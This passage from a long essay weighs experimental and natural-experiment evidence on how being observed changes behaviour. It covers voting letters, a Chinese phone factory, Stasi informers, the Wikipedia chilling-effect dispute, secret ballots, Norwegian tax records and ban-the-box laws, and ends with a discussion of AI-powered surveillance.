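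Observation also had less effect outside the laboratory, where the correlation was 0.077, compared with 0.170 inside. In the example above, the lower figure would mean that 54 percent of the watched people helped, compared with 46 percent of the others. The field figure is the better guide to ordinary life, where people are busy and often don't notice who can see them.

Even in a laboratory, a real observer sometimes makes no detectable difference. In *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), participants chose repeatedly between finishing the session sooner and saving electricity that a bank of lights would otherwise waste. Having someone present did not make them save more. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers knew the results, so they had no reason to hide a disappointing finding. Perhaps the participants doubted that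 anyone would think less of them for wasting a little electricity to go home sooner.

### Neighbours who can see who signed up and who voted

Observation had a much larger effect when the observers were neighbours. For *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2013), Yoeli and colleagues worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners when high demand threatened a blackout. Everyone benefits from avoiding a blackout, including people who refuse. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing complexes with 2,413 residents. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, and others only for a code that neighbours couldn't link to a person.

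Three times as many people signed up when their neighbours could identify them. The effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment, which the company had offered before. It was also larger among owners than among renters, who move more often and so benefit less from a good reputation in the building.

People may be right to expect a reward for visible kindness. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created profiles on a website whose members do one another favours for free. The profiles differed only in their record of past favours. Members were more likely to agree to a request for help if the profile showed that the person asking had helped others. The website records every favour, so its members can check who has helped others more easily than neighbours can, who have to rely on memory and gossip.

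The best-known experiment of this kind used records that were already public. Before a Michigan primary election in August 2006, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, sent one of four letters to each of 80,000 households and nothing to about 100,000 others. The letters put increasing pressure on people to vote:

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
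| Reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Reminder, and notice that researchers would study who voted | 32.2% |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

The last letter also promised an updated list after the election, so people knew their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. This letter raised turnout by about eight percentage points, which Campaigns & Elections' *I Know What You Did Last Election* calls remarkably strong compared with other ways of getting people to vote. The notice about researchers raised turnout by less than one point more than the plain reminder did. Like the young Facebook users in Toronto, Michigan's voters seem to have cared more about people they knew than about an institution.

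J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that many households that received their neighbours' voting records phoned to ask to be taken off the mailing list. The turnout figures don't measure that annoyance. J-PAL also reports that a historic presidential contest later overshadowed the effect of the pressure, presumably because many people already had a strong reason to vote.

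The letters revealed whether people had voted but not whom they had voted for. Someone who feared his neighbours' disapproval could satisfy them by turning up and still choose the candidate they hated. The experiment therefore shows that visibility can increase turnout while a secret ballot protects the voter's choice. It doesn't suggest that also revealing people's choices would have improved the election.

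### Pictures of eyes

If people react to observers without thinking, a picture of eyes might influence them almost as much as a person watching. Haley and Fessler (2005) asked people at computers to divide money with an anonymous stranger. Nearly twice as many gave something when the screen showed a pair of stylised eyes. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) tested this in a university coffee room where people paid into an honesty box. For ten weeks they alternated between a picture of eyes and a picture of flowers above the price list, and people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

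Later work has not supported such large effects. Nettle and colleagues pooled several experiments in 2013 and concluded that eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the amount. In 2016, Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses covering more studies and found no overall effect on generosity. Sparks and Barclay had already suggested that any effect wears off quickly. Matland and Murray found that eyes on a letter did not increase voting.

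Bradley and colleagues did find a small correlation, 0.100, for methods that only make people feel watched. But they included methods other than pictures, such as sentence puzzles meant to put people in a public frame of mind, and some studies that Northover and colleagues had left out. The coffee room experiment is therefore a poor basis for policy. People may ignore a picture of eyes because it can't report what they do to anyone.

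### A curtain in a phone factory

Most people approve of giving and voting, and an observer can easily see whether someone has done either, but skilled work is harder to judge from a distance. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and was then the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones. Its managers could see across floors several football fields long and tell each person's job by the colour of their hat. Three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the production lines for a month, and only three managers knew who they were.

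The students' new colleagues taught them two ways of doing many tasks. The official way to label circuit boards, for example, was to attach barcode stickers one at a time and later take each board out of its rack to scan it. Workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, then attached them with one hand. One student thought this was at least four times as fast. When a manager approached, they went back to the official method. Assistants on the line kept a lookout, and the open floor and coloured hats gave everyone plenty of warning.

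Workers told the students that managers set rules without knowing how the work was done. Explaining a better method took time, and managers wanted data that the workers didn't have. Someone who broke the rules to fix a problem might also get the blame for causing it. Workers earned a flat rate per shift and were hiding ways to produce more, so laziness doesn't explain the secrecy. They hid other things too, including extra people at stations meant for one. Their hourly production figures also matched the target suspiciously closely.

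Bernstein had planned to test the effect of making the lines more visible. While preparing the experiment, he had a curtain hung between two lines, and a worker said they could be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line. He tried her idea instead. He chose two lines at random, each with a day shift and a night shift, and surrounded them with curtains for five months. The 28 shifts on the other lines worked in the open as before.

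Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. The estimated gain is about 15 to 25 devices an hour, or roughly 7 to 12 percent, depending on the statistical method. People sometimes work harder just because researchers are studying them, but output on the curtained lines also rose at night, from 212 to 247, and the night shift believed the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing.

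Workers gave three main reasons for the improvement. They could fix small problems without anyone accusing them of breaking the rules, they could try out ideas before having to defend them, and they no longer wasted time on interruptions or on pretending to follow the official method. Workers moved to whichever station had fallen behind and learned their neighbours' jobs. On one line they copied down English error messages they couldn't read, and an assistant had an engineer translate them. The students counted 16 innovations that the workers tried in the first week.

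This is good evidence that privacy can help people work together, but the workers had a particular kind of privacy. Managers couldn't see their methods, but they could still follow each line's output and defects by computer. Prat recommends much the same arrangement in his model of the fund manager. Workers inside the curtain could also see more of what their colleagues were really doing, because nobody had to pretend. We can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if each worker had a separate curtain. Bernstein mentions a study of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when they were in sight of faster colleagues.

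Only two of about sixteen lines in a single factory had curtains, and Bernstein could not take the curtains down again to see whether output fell. He also measured output per line rather than per worker. Before the experiment, one student had counted 17 people at 13 stations. If the curtains made it easier to keep extra people on a line, output per worker may have risen less.

The factory is a difficult case for Posner's view that hiding facts from an employer is like fraud. Workers there deceived their managers about how they made phones, and the managers got more phones as a result. Posner could answer that the company would have gained even more by learning the workers' tricks and teaching them to everyone. But managers would first have had to convince workers that nobody would get into trouble for revealing the tricks, and without that assurance all the factory's suggestion boxes stayed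 empty.

### Effort withheld from employers who impose control

Workers who resent an employer's control can respond by doing less. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave people playing workers 120 points each, worth real money. A worker could pass any number of points to an employer, who received double. Before the worker decided, the employer could require at least 10 points or leave the choice open.

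Workers gave an average of 23 points when the employer left the choice open and 17.5 when the employer required at least 10. The requirement would have helped the employer if workers were purely selfish, because they would have given 10 points instead of nothing. Falk and Kosfeld think workers took the requirement as a sign of distrust. The drop in the average almost disappeared when the minimum was 20 points, because a higher minimum forces the least generous workers to give more.

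The experiment varied whether the employer set a minimum, not whether the worker was observed, since the employer learned how much the worker had given in either case. It is evidence only about watching that people take as an insult. Bank clerks may accept a camera in every branch but resent one their manager has pointed at a single desk. Other researchers have reproduced the loss of effort and found that it disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. This suggests that workers might object less to mutual observation than to one-way observation, though those researchers tested rules rather than cameras.

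People may react differently to an AI system than to a human supervisor. In two experiments in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 157 and 117 people came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored and judged them. Those under the algorithm performed worse and complained more. In another experiment, 814 people who imagined working in a call centre were less inclined to resist an algorithm meant to help them improve than one meant to evaluate them.

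Those were single sessions with people who had no job to lose, so they can't show what AI monitoring does to a workforce over a year. An employee might get used to the software, learn to fool it, or leave. But the call-centre result fits what the factory workers said. They weren't troubled by computers that counted finished phones, but they hid from people who might punish them for how they made the phones.

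### Telling people how much others cheat

In Bernstein's factory, observers could see individual workers. Popitz was more concerned about what happens when everyone learns how many people break a rule, even if nobody learns who they are. To test this, Diekmann and colleagues had 466 people roll a die in private and report the number. A report of one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports would earn an average of 2.50 francs, so the researchers could estimate how much people lied overall.

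Some participants then saw what other people had reported, either in an earlier experiment or in their own group, and everyone rolled again. *“The Preventive Effect of Ignorance” on the Compliance with Social Norms*, a presentation of the results, reports that average claims rose by 0.25 francs among people who saw the earlier experiment's results and by 0.27 among those who saw their own group's. Claims fell by 0.23 francs among people who saw neither.

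The gap of about half a franc is statistically significant and supports Popitz. Since the experiment had no punishments, the result also suggests that people follow a rule partly because others do, not only because they fear getting caught. But almost half of the gap comes from the unexplained fall among people who learned nothing, and neither rise is significant on its own.

In *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, Rauhut (2013) then examined what people had believed beforehand. He put 240 people into groups of ten and had them roll twelve times in each of four paid rounds. Some had to guess what the rest of their group had reported, and were paid for good guesses. Some of these guessers saw the true figures before the next round, while others never did.

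Learning how much others lied had no significant effect on lying on average, because it led some people to lie more and others to lie less. Among people who had underestimated how much others lied, an estimated 25.6 percent lied if they saw the true figures, compared with 12.7 percent if they did not. Among those who had overestimated it, an estimated 21.8 percent lied if they saw the figures, compared with 56.3 percent if they did not.

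This is a serious limit on Popitz's theory, which assumes that people underestimate how often others break rules. If taxpayers think that nearly everyone cheats, a survey showing that one in ten does could make them more honest. However, Rauhut sorted people by their guesses in each round, and the true figures from earlier rounds had already influenced some of those guesses. The people he compared may therefore have differed in more than what they had learned, so the effects could be smaller than they look.

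The dice experiments also can't show whether a rule deserves to survive. *The preventive effect of ignorance* (Rauhut, 2013) gives the example of East Germany, where people disapproved less of watching forbidden Western television as rooftop aerials revealed how many households were doing it. Exposure weakened the rule, as Popitz expected, and most of the people who lived under it were better off without it.

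### What changes when people have years to adapt

The dice experiments lasted one session, and the Michigan letters concerned one election. Participants could gain at most five francs from a single lie about a die, and nobody risked a marriage, a career or prison. People with more at stake might respond more strongly to observers, or take more trouble to avoid them.

Participants also had no time to rearrange their lives. Someone who expects to be watched for years can choose different friends, stop going to certain meetings, or look for a less inquisitive employer. They can also get used to observers and ignore them. Experiments that last an afternoon can't measure these changes, so the effects they find could be larger or smaller than those of permanent observation.

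The Chinese factory is a partial exception. The workers had been constantly visible long before the researchers arrived, and they had developed lookouts, false figures and a second way of doing their jobs. Observation also did the most measurable harm there. This may be because people need time to learn how to hide, or because assembling phones leaves more room for improvement than signing a form does.

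Experimenters who study cooperation usually choose acts that nearly everyone approves of, and count an increase in them as a success. But the same pressure can enforce a bad norm, as in Hanson's society of hat-wearers, where an experimenter who counted only hats would also record an increase as a success.

People in these experiments usually cooperated a little more when others could see them. This counts against the claim that cooperation fails without privacy, at least for modest increases in observation. But none of the experiments made everything visible. The Californians who signed up in front of their neighbours still had privacy at home, and nobody knows whether they would have been as public-spirited if their neighbours could watch them there too.

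## Natural experiments with state spying, secret ballots and public records

Governments can change how much privacy millions of people have and keep the change in place for decades, which researchers can't do. But when a change affects some people and not others who are otherwise similar, researchers can compare the two groups in what they call a natural experiment. The usual weakness is that the groups may not have been similar, because officials rarely pick at random whom to watch or which records to open.

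### Living among informers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, in a country of roughly 17 million people. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi usually chose them itself and turned volunteers away. It had some people arrested, but it preferred quieter methods, such as spreading half-true stories to ruin a person's reputation. People it suspected, and their relatives, might also lose a promotion or a university place.

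Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether East Germans who had lived among more informers were worse off after reunification. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. In a county of 50,000 people, the average share amounts to 190 informers, and a share one standard deviation higher amounts to about 260.

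Comparing such counties directly would be misleading. The Stasi recruited more informers where it expected opposition or where there were important factories, and those places might have had different levels of trust or income anyway. *Der lange Schatten der Stasi-Überwachung* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) instead compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany's districts had no real political power and carried out orders from Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to control their territory, and some relied on informers much more than others. The neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws and economic system, but could have very different numbers of informers. In the ideal case the paper describes, the two counties are alike in every other way.

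One of the two counties might still have had extra informers for a local reason, such as a rebellious factory. So the researchers predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the other counties of its district, and used only the part of the difference between counties that this average explained. A rebellious factory in one county would have little effect on how many informers the Stasi recruited in the others.

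They then followed East Germans who had joined a survey in June 1990, and classified them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of informers reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. It also reduced income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily spied-on counties were less interested in politics, less inclined to vote, less likely to start a business and more likely to retaliate when wronged.

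The district borders used in this comparison were not arbitrary, because the government wanted to group certain industries together when it drew them in 1952. Lichter and colleagues reply that the process was chaotic and seldom achieved this. They also adjust for each county's industries, its votes in 1933 and the strength of its protests in 1953. The effects were larger at borders that ran through an old province, where people on both sides shared a history, which makes it less likely that old regional differences explain the results. However, a district with a zealous Stasi chief may also have had zealous school inspectors, who could account for some of the effect.

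A more important problem for a study of privacy is that the Stasi acted on what it learned. A student who lost a university place because of an informer's report would probably earn less for life, even if he still trusted people. Lichter and colleagues found that differences in education were a main reason for the economic losses. They think distrust led people to invest less in education, but exclusion from university would produce some of the same pattern. The 84 euros therefore measure the economic harm done by the Stasi's whole system, of which surveillance was one part.

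Some of the distrust may also have come after reunification, when Germany let people read their own files and some learned that a friend or a husband had informed on them. The survey measured trust in strangers in 2003 and 2008, so it can't separate the effect of living among informers from the effect of finding out who they were.

The study is good evidence that spying of this kind makes society work worse, and that the damage can last for decades after the spying ends. It may understate the damage, because every county had some informers and the researchers could only compare more spying with less. But it doesn't show that society cannot exist without privacy. East Germany lasted for forty years with this system, and its people went on working, marrying and raising children.

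### Wikipedia's readers after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about how the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. The agency had been doing this for years, but that month the public learned more about it. If that knowledge had a chilling effect, people should have become warier of reading about sensitive subjects.

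In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested this with 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a US government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was 3.45 for dirty bombs and 2.07 for Nigeria.

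Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by about 19 percent. But a simple average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline that had already begun. Penney therefore fitted two straight lines to the data, one for each period, using the equation

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error.

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in that month, and β₃ is the change in the trend. If people had merely been losing interest in terrorism all along, β₁ would be negative and β₂ and β₃ would be close to zero.

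Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership in two of the months. For the other 47 articles, he found a sudden drop of 694,000 views, or just under 25 percent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000.

All of English Wikipedia lost about 15 percent of its views in the same month, so at most about ten percentage points of the drop were specific to the terrorism articles. Penney also looked at related articles that he thought would worry nobody, on subjects such as bridges and government departments. Views of infrastructure articles fell by only 2 percent. Views of 23 articles on domestic security fell by about 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney writes that the fall for the security articles was statistically insignificant, although his table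 marks it as significant. It became insignificant once he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, while the drop for the terrorism articles remained significant.

### The dispute over Penney's method

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney as an expert when it sued the NSA, and the government's lawyers hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to answer him. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) argued that the disclosures couldn't have caused the articles' decline, because 35 of the 48 had their best month before May 2013. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an article can have its best month during a war in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013 for another reason. Salzberg also objected that only half of the monthly figures fell inside the 95 percent band around Penney's lines. But such a band normally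 shows how uncertain the line is, and most of the points can lie outside it.

His better objection is that total views peaked in April and were already falling in May. Penney's equation allows for only one break, in June, so it tends to put a decline there even if the decline began a little earlier. The Boston Marathon bombing is an obvious reason for the April peak. Two homemade bombs killed three people there on 15 April 2013, and many people presumably looked up bombs.

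Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that Salzberg had concentrated on articles that few people would be nervous about reading, such as those on Pakistan and Iran. He showed that views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate (a fertiliser used in explosives), all dropped in June. But a bombing would make these same articles popular for a few weeks, which weakens his evidence. Penney also replaced the ammonium nitrate article's 138,000 views in April with 49,000, the average of March and May. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that the May peak in Penney's graph appeared only because of this replacement.

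Salzberg also noted that students read less Wikipedia in summer and that Penney had left out readers on mobile phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review, had also pointed out the omission of phone readers. Phones' share of Wikipedia views rose from about 12 percent at the start of the period to 32 percent at the end. If total reading had stayed the same, that shift alone would have cut views on ordinary computers by about 23 percent. But the shift was gradual, so it explains the downward trend better than it explains a sudden drop, and it should have affected articles on bridges as well.

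Penney suggested that the chilling effect might be permanent. When Salzberg added data up to 2018 and roughly adjusted for phone use, he found no lasting decline. Views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level.

Research on Google searches has a similar problem. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found searches for sensitive terms fell about 5 percent after the disclosures. Lumley (2014), a statistician, observed that American searches in other private categories fell about as much as those that might interest the government. He wrote that either something else was going on or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The second explanation is plausible, since a person may fear embarrassment more than arrest.

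According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the judge dismissed the case in December 2019, without settling the matter, because Wikimedia had not shown that the NSA was monitoring its communications.

Some readers probably avoided these articles for a while. But the summer, the shift to phones and fading interest in the Boston bombing could explain much of the drop, and nobody has shown how much of it Snowden's leaks caused. Penney's data also don't record which country readers were in, so he couldn't check whether people who had more to fear from the NSA reacted more strongly. A temporary loss of perhaps a tenth of the readers would matter for democracy, but it is much less serious than an opposition being unable to organise.

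### Votes that nobody can prove

The evidence that democracy needs privacy is much stronger for voting. In most democracies, voters may tell anyone who they voted for, but the voting booth is meant to stop them from proving it.

Suppose a contractor wants a friendly mayor and offers 1,000 tenants $20 each for their votes. Each tenant would be $1,000 better off if the other candidate won. But a single vote has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, so each tenant's vote is worth about ten cents to her, and she sells it. If they all sell and the contractor's candidate wins, the tenants together will have gained $20,000 and lost $1 million.

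The contractor will pay for votes only if he can see the ballots and check that people voted as agreed. If he can't, a tenant can take the $20 and vote for the other candidate, so the contractor has little reason to offer it. Threats also depend on checking. A landlord who says he will evict everyone who votes for the left can't frighten tenants who are sure he will never find out how they voted.

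Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory, even for a voter who would like to sell his vote and has found a buyer. If it were optional, a landlord would ask to see his tenants' ballots. Those who had voted his way would happily agree, so he could take a refusal to mean that a tenant had voted against him, and before long nearly everyone would show him. The law can protect tenants who want to keep their ballots secret only by preventing all tenants from showing theirs.

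Chile made its ballot effectively secret in 1958. Until then, parties printed their own ballots, so a landowner could hand a worker a chosen party's ballot and have someone watch him put it in the box. The reform replaced the party ballots with a single official ballot that voters marked in private.

Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, explain why landowners had been able to control votes so cheaply. An employer who can't watch his workers all day has a reason to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, because they will then work hard to avoid dismissal. If a worker gets the equivalent of $50 a month on the estate and could get $35 elsewhere, the fear of losing $15 a month makes him work. If his landlord can see his ballot, the same fear makes him vote as he is told, at no extra cost to the landlord.

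If this is right, secrecy should have made the most difference where many people depended on a landlord. Baland and Robinson compared areas with many and few *inquilinos*, workers who lived on the estates and farmed small plots there. Before the reform, right-wing parties, which most landowners supported, did much better in areas with many *inquilinos*. After the reform, that difference disappeared.

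Chile also legalized the Communist Party again in 1958, and the party could have taken votes from the right in any area. This would explain the result only if it took more votes where *inquilinos* were common. That is possible, since they were poor, but they could have followed a new preference only if their landlords couldn't see their ballots. The figures also describe areas, not individual voters. Even so, the change appeared where the theory predicted it, and the theory doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Chile.

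Elections can be held without secrecy. British voters declared their choices aloud until 1872, and citizens of two Swiss cantons still vote on laws by raising their hands in a public square. But free elections require private voting when many voters depend on somebody else for a home or a job. Otherwise, a few employers can decide the result even if everyone's vote is counted.

John Stuart Mill worried a lot about social pressure, but he opposed the secret ballot. He thought people held their votes in trust for everybody else and should therefore have to cast them in public. His argument works better for members of parliament, whose constituents can't hold them to account without knowing how they voted. But public voting also lets a lobbyist who has paid for a member's vote check it.

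The secret ballot also hides less than it seems to. As the letters to voters in Michigan showed, party workers can still see who votes, so they can pay opponents to stay at home. A voter can photograph her ballot to prove how she voted, and a woman who votes by post may have to fill in her ballot in front of her husband.

### Everyone's income online

Norway did the opposite of Chile and made a private fact easier to see. Norwegians' tax records have been public since the nineteenth century, but for most of that time people had to visit a local office and look through a list. In 2001 newspapers put the records online, and people could look up a neighbour's income in seconds.

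*Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) compared municipalities where putting income records online made more or less difference. In some, people had long been able to get printed catalogues of everyone's income, so the internet added little. Elsewhere, business owners suddenly became much more visible, and their reported income rose by about 3 percent compared with that of business owners in the places with catalogues.

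The likely reason is that a builder who reported a small income and bought a large boat now had to worry about what his neighbours would think, or whom they would tell. Business owners were the right people to study because employees can hide little of their pay, which employers report directly to the tax office. The main doubt is about the comparison group, since the places with catalogues tended to be small and business there may have been growing at a different rate for other reasons. The researchers also cannot tell directly whether owners became more honest or simply earned more.

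Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study how the same change affected people who had nothing to hide. Richer Norwegians were already happier on average than poorer ones, but after 2001 the gap in happiness grew by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. The increase was larger among people with better internet access, who could look up incomes more easily, and Germany saw no similar change.

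People with good internet access may differ from others in many ways, and the surveys rely on self-reported happiness. A wider gap in happiness is also hard to count as a loss, because it could mean that the poor felt worse, that the rich felt better, or both. A poorly paid worker who finds out what others earn may be unhappy about it and still be glad to know, especially if it helps him ask for a raise. But most of the people who lost privacy in Norway were not the ones whose behaviour improved. A cleaner whose employer already reported all her earnings lost her privacy along with the builder. Publishing only the incomes of business owners might have brought in much of the extra tax while exposing fewer people.

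Until 2014 Norwegians could look up one another's tax records without the other person knowing. That year the tax authority started letting people see who had searched for them. Searches fell from about 16.5 million a year to about 2 million, though the records were as open as before. Evidently people were unwilling to make most of these searches if the other person could find out.

### Taking the criminal-record question off the form

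Many American states and cities have removed the box on job applications that people tick if they have a criminal conviction. Supporters of these "ban the box" laws hope that employers will get to know applicants before learning about their records, which employers can usually still check later. Because the laws hide a fact that employers want to know, Posner's theory predicts that somebody else will be worse off.

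If Strahilevitz's argument about statistical discrimination is right, removing the conviction box from job applications will hurt applicants whose race employers associate with crime. Suppose 100 Black men and 100 white men apply to an employer who won't hire anyone with a conviction, and he believes that 30 of the Black men and 10 of the white men have one. With the box on the form, he rejects everyone who ticks it and can treat the other 70 Black men and 90 white men alike. Without it, he may assume that each Black applicant has a 30 percent chance of having a conviction and call the white applicants first. The 70 Black men with clean records are then worse off, and the 10 white men with convictions gain the most.

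Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a typically Black or a typically white name and whether he had a conviction. Employers who asked about convictions called back applicants without one 63 percent more often than applicants with one.

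At firms that had to remove the box, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the removal and 43 percent more after it. The law changed nothing for the many other firms that had never asked the question. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in the racial gap at those firms from the change at the firms that removed the box. This removes the effect of anything that altered hiring at both kinds of firm, such as a busier season.

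This is strong evidence because the researchers invented the applicants and controlled every difference between them. But the study measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it covered only young men applying for fairly low-skilled work soon after the laws changed. Employers may also have reacted to the names for reasons unrelated to crime, though that wouldn't explain why the gap grew when the box was removed.

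Agan and Starr think employers were overestimating how many Black applicants had convictions. If so, these employers were turning away good workers by mistake, and competition had not yet corrected the error.

Strahilevitz would instead have the government make more information about individuals available, so that employers have less reason to rely on race. That would help the 70 Black men with clean records in the example, but employers would again see the records of the other 30. Many of them may have committed one offence years ago, and they need work too. A government could also hide names as well as records, so that employers would have nothing to guess from until the interview. Or it could give employers better information, such as references from a recent job, so that an old conviction would count for less.

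Strahilevitz's argument that privacy can cause discrimination by hiding facts about individuals applies only when people can see a group trait that they think is a good substitute for the hidden fact, and are free to act on their guess.

### Who was watching and what they could do

| Who was watching | What they could see | Could the watched look back? | What the watchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
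| The Stasi | Private conversations and conduct | No, until the files opened | Block careers, ruin reputations, arrest people |
| The NSA | Internet traffic | Very little, until the 2013 disclosures | Unclear to most readers |
| Chilean landlords before 1958 | How a worker voted | Yes, but it did him little good | Take away his job and home |
| Norwegians online | Anyone's income | Yes, and from 2014 they could see who had searched | Gossip, envy or report a suspected tax cheat |
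| American employers with the box | Whether an applicant had a conviction | Hardly | Refuse an interview |

How much people can see about others doesn't reliably predict how much harm they will do with it. The landlord could control a man's vote by learning how he voted a few times in a decade, while Norwegians could see the income of everyone in the country and mostly did nothing worse than gossip. The landlord could also do more harm than a neighbour who knew just as much, because his worker couldn't easily leave.

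Being able to watch the watcher helps people when it gives them some hold over him. Norwegians who looked up a neighbour had to go on living next door to her, and they usually didn't search once she could see who had looked. Chilean workers knew how their landlord voted but had no way to punish him for it. The Stasi's victims could eventually read their files, which let them avoid friends who had betrayed them but could not restore their careers.

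Chile's official ballot and ban-the-box laws both hid a fact from someone powerful, but the ballot worked much better. An employer who can't see criminal records can still sort applicants by guessing from their race, and the guess is of some use to him even if it is often wrong. Guessing doesn't help a landlord who wants to change how his workers vote. If he evicts people because they look left-wing, a worker gains nothing by voting for the right, since the landlord will judge him by his looks either way. The ballot also stops voters from proving how they voted, whereas a job applicant with a clean record can still mention it in his cover letter.

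## AI systems that watch people

The Stasi relied on informers partly because only a person could listen to a conversation and judge whether it mattered. Software can now do much of this listening and judging. That reduces people's privacy even where nobody puts up a new camera, because many facts about them stayed hidden only because finding them took too much time.

### What AI makes cheap

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes three changes: people record more, can process far more of what they have recorded, and can infer more from it.

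The ability to record people grew before the ability to analyse the recordings. Police could never afford to post an officer on every corner, but shopkeepers buy their own cameras, which together can cover most of a city. For years hardly anyone watched the footage. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, points out that London's many cameras do little to help people whose bicycles are stolen. The NSA also collected more than it could analyse. Ball writes that after Snowden's disclosures, the agency could show little for the billions it had spent except the discovery of one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

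AI removes the limit that the cost of human labor puts on surveillance. Suppose a detective investigating a murder needs half an hour, at $60 an hour, to go through one person's phone records. With $3,000 she can check 100 people, so she picks those with some link to the victim. If a language model can read the records for three cents a person, the same money covers 100,000 people. American law forbids "unreasonable" searches, and the LessWrong essay suggests that people's sense of what is reasonable has depended partly on cost. If reading records becomes nearly free, police lose a practical reason to limit whom they search.

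Inference can expose people who thought they had revealed nothing. A reader of the essay recalled a university game in which students hunted one another with toy weapons. He was given a woman's name at nine in the morning, found her Facebook page, worked out which lecture she had to attend, and caught her leaving it at ten. This took only public information and some effort. Another reader noted that a recent model can recognise the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of text she hasn't published. Writers who want to stay anonymous can ask a model to paraphrase their text first, but they have to think to do so.

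Some AI systems infer traits that people have good reason to hide. In 2018 Wang and Kosinski trained a program to guess sexual orientation from dating photographs. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human judges, in a test where random guessing would have scored 50 percent. When it labelled a man gay, it would be wrong more often in the general population, where most men are straight. If 50 men in 1,000 were gay and the program were right about 80 percent of both groups, it would label 230 men gay, of whom 190 would be straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, those 190 would be in danger along with the 40 gay men it identified. Critics think the program mostly recognised styling choices, which a man could change if he knew which ones it used.

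### Current uses in the United States and China

*25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) describes how widely American officials and companies were using such tools by September 2026. Immigration officers used them to find migrants and monitor protesters. Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, ran facial recognition on its visitors. Cameras made by Flock recorded number plates on roads and in car parks. The director of the FBI had confirmed to Congress that his agency buys information about Americans from data brokers and intends to continue.

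Schneier and Cohn complain that nobody has published a full comparison of the cameras' costs and benefits. Flock treats a police search that finds a match in its database as a solved crime. The cameras may still solve crimes, but without good studies the public has to rely on anecdotes from the police and the companies that sell the equipment.

Ball imagines a further step, in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that befriend protesters and join their private chat groups. The scenario is hypothetical, but he thinks existing models could do this. Such informers would cost far less than the Stasi's and might do similar damage to trust, since protesters would have to wonder whether a new member was a person.

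The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with news reports of unrest. Police bought more of it after protests. To test whether the technology then reduced protests, the researchers used the weather, since people protest more on pleasant days. Good weather increased protests less in places where police had already bought more facial recognition.

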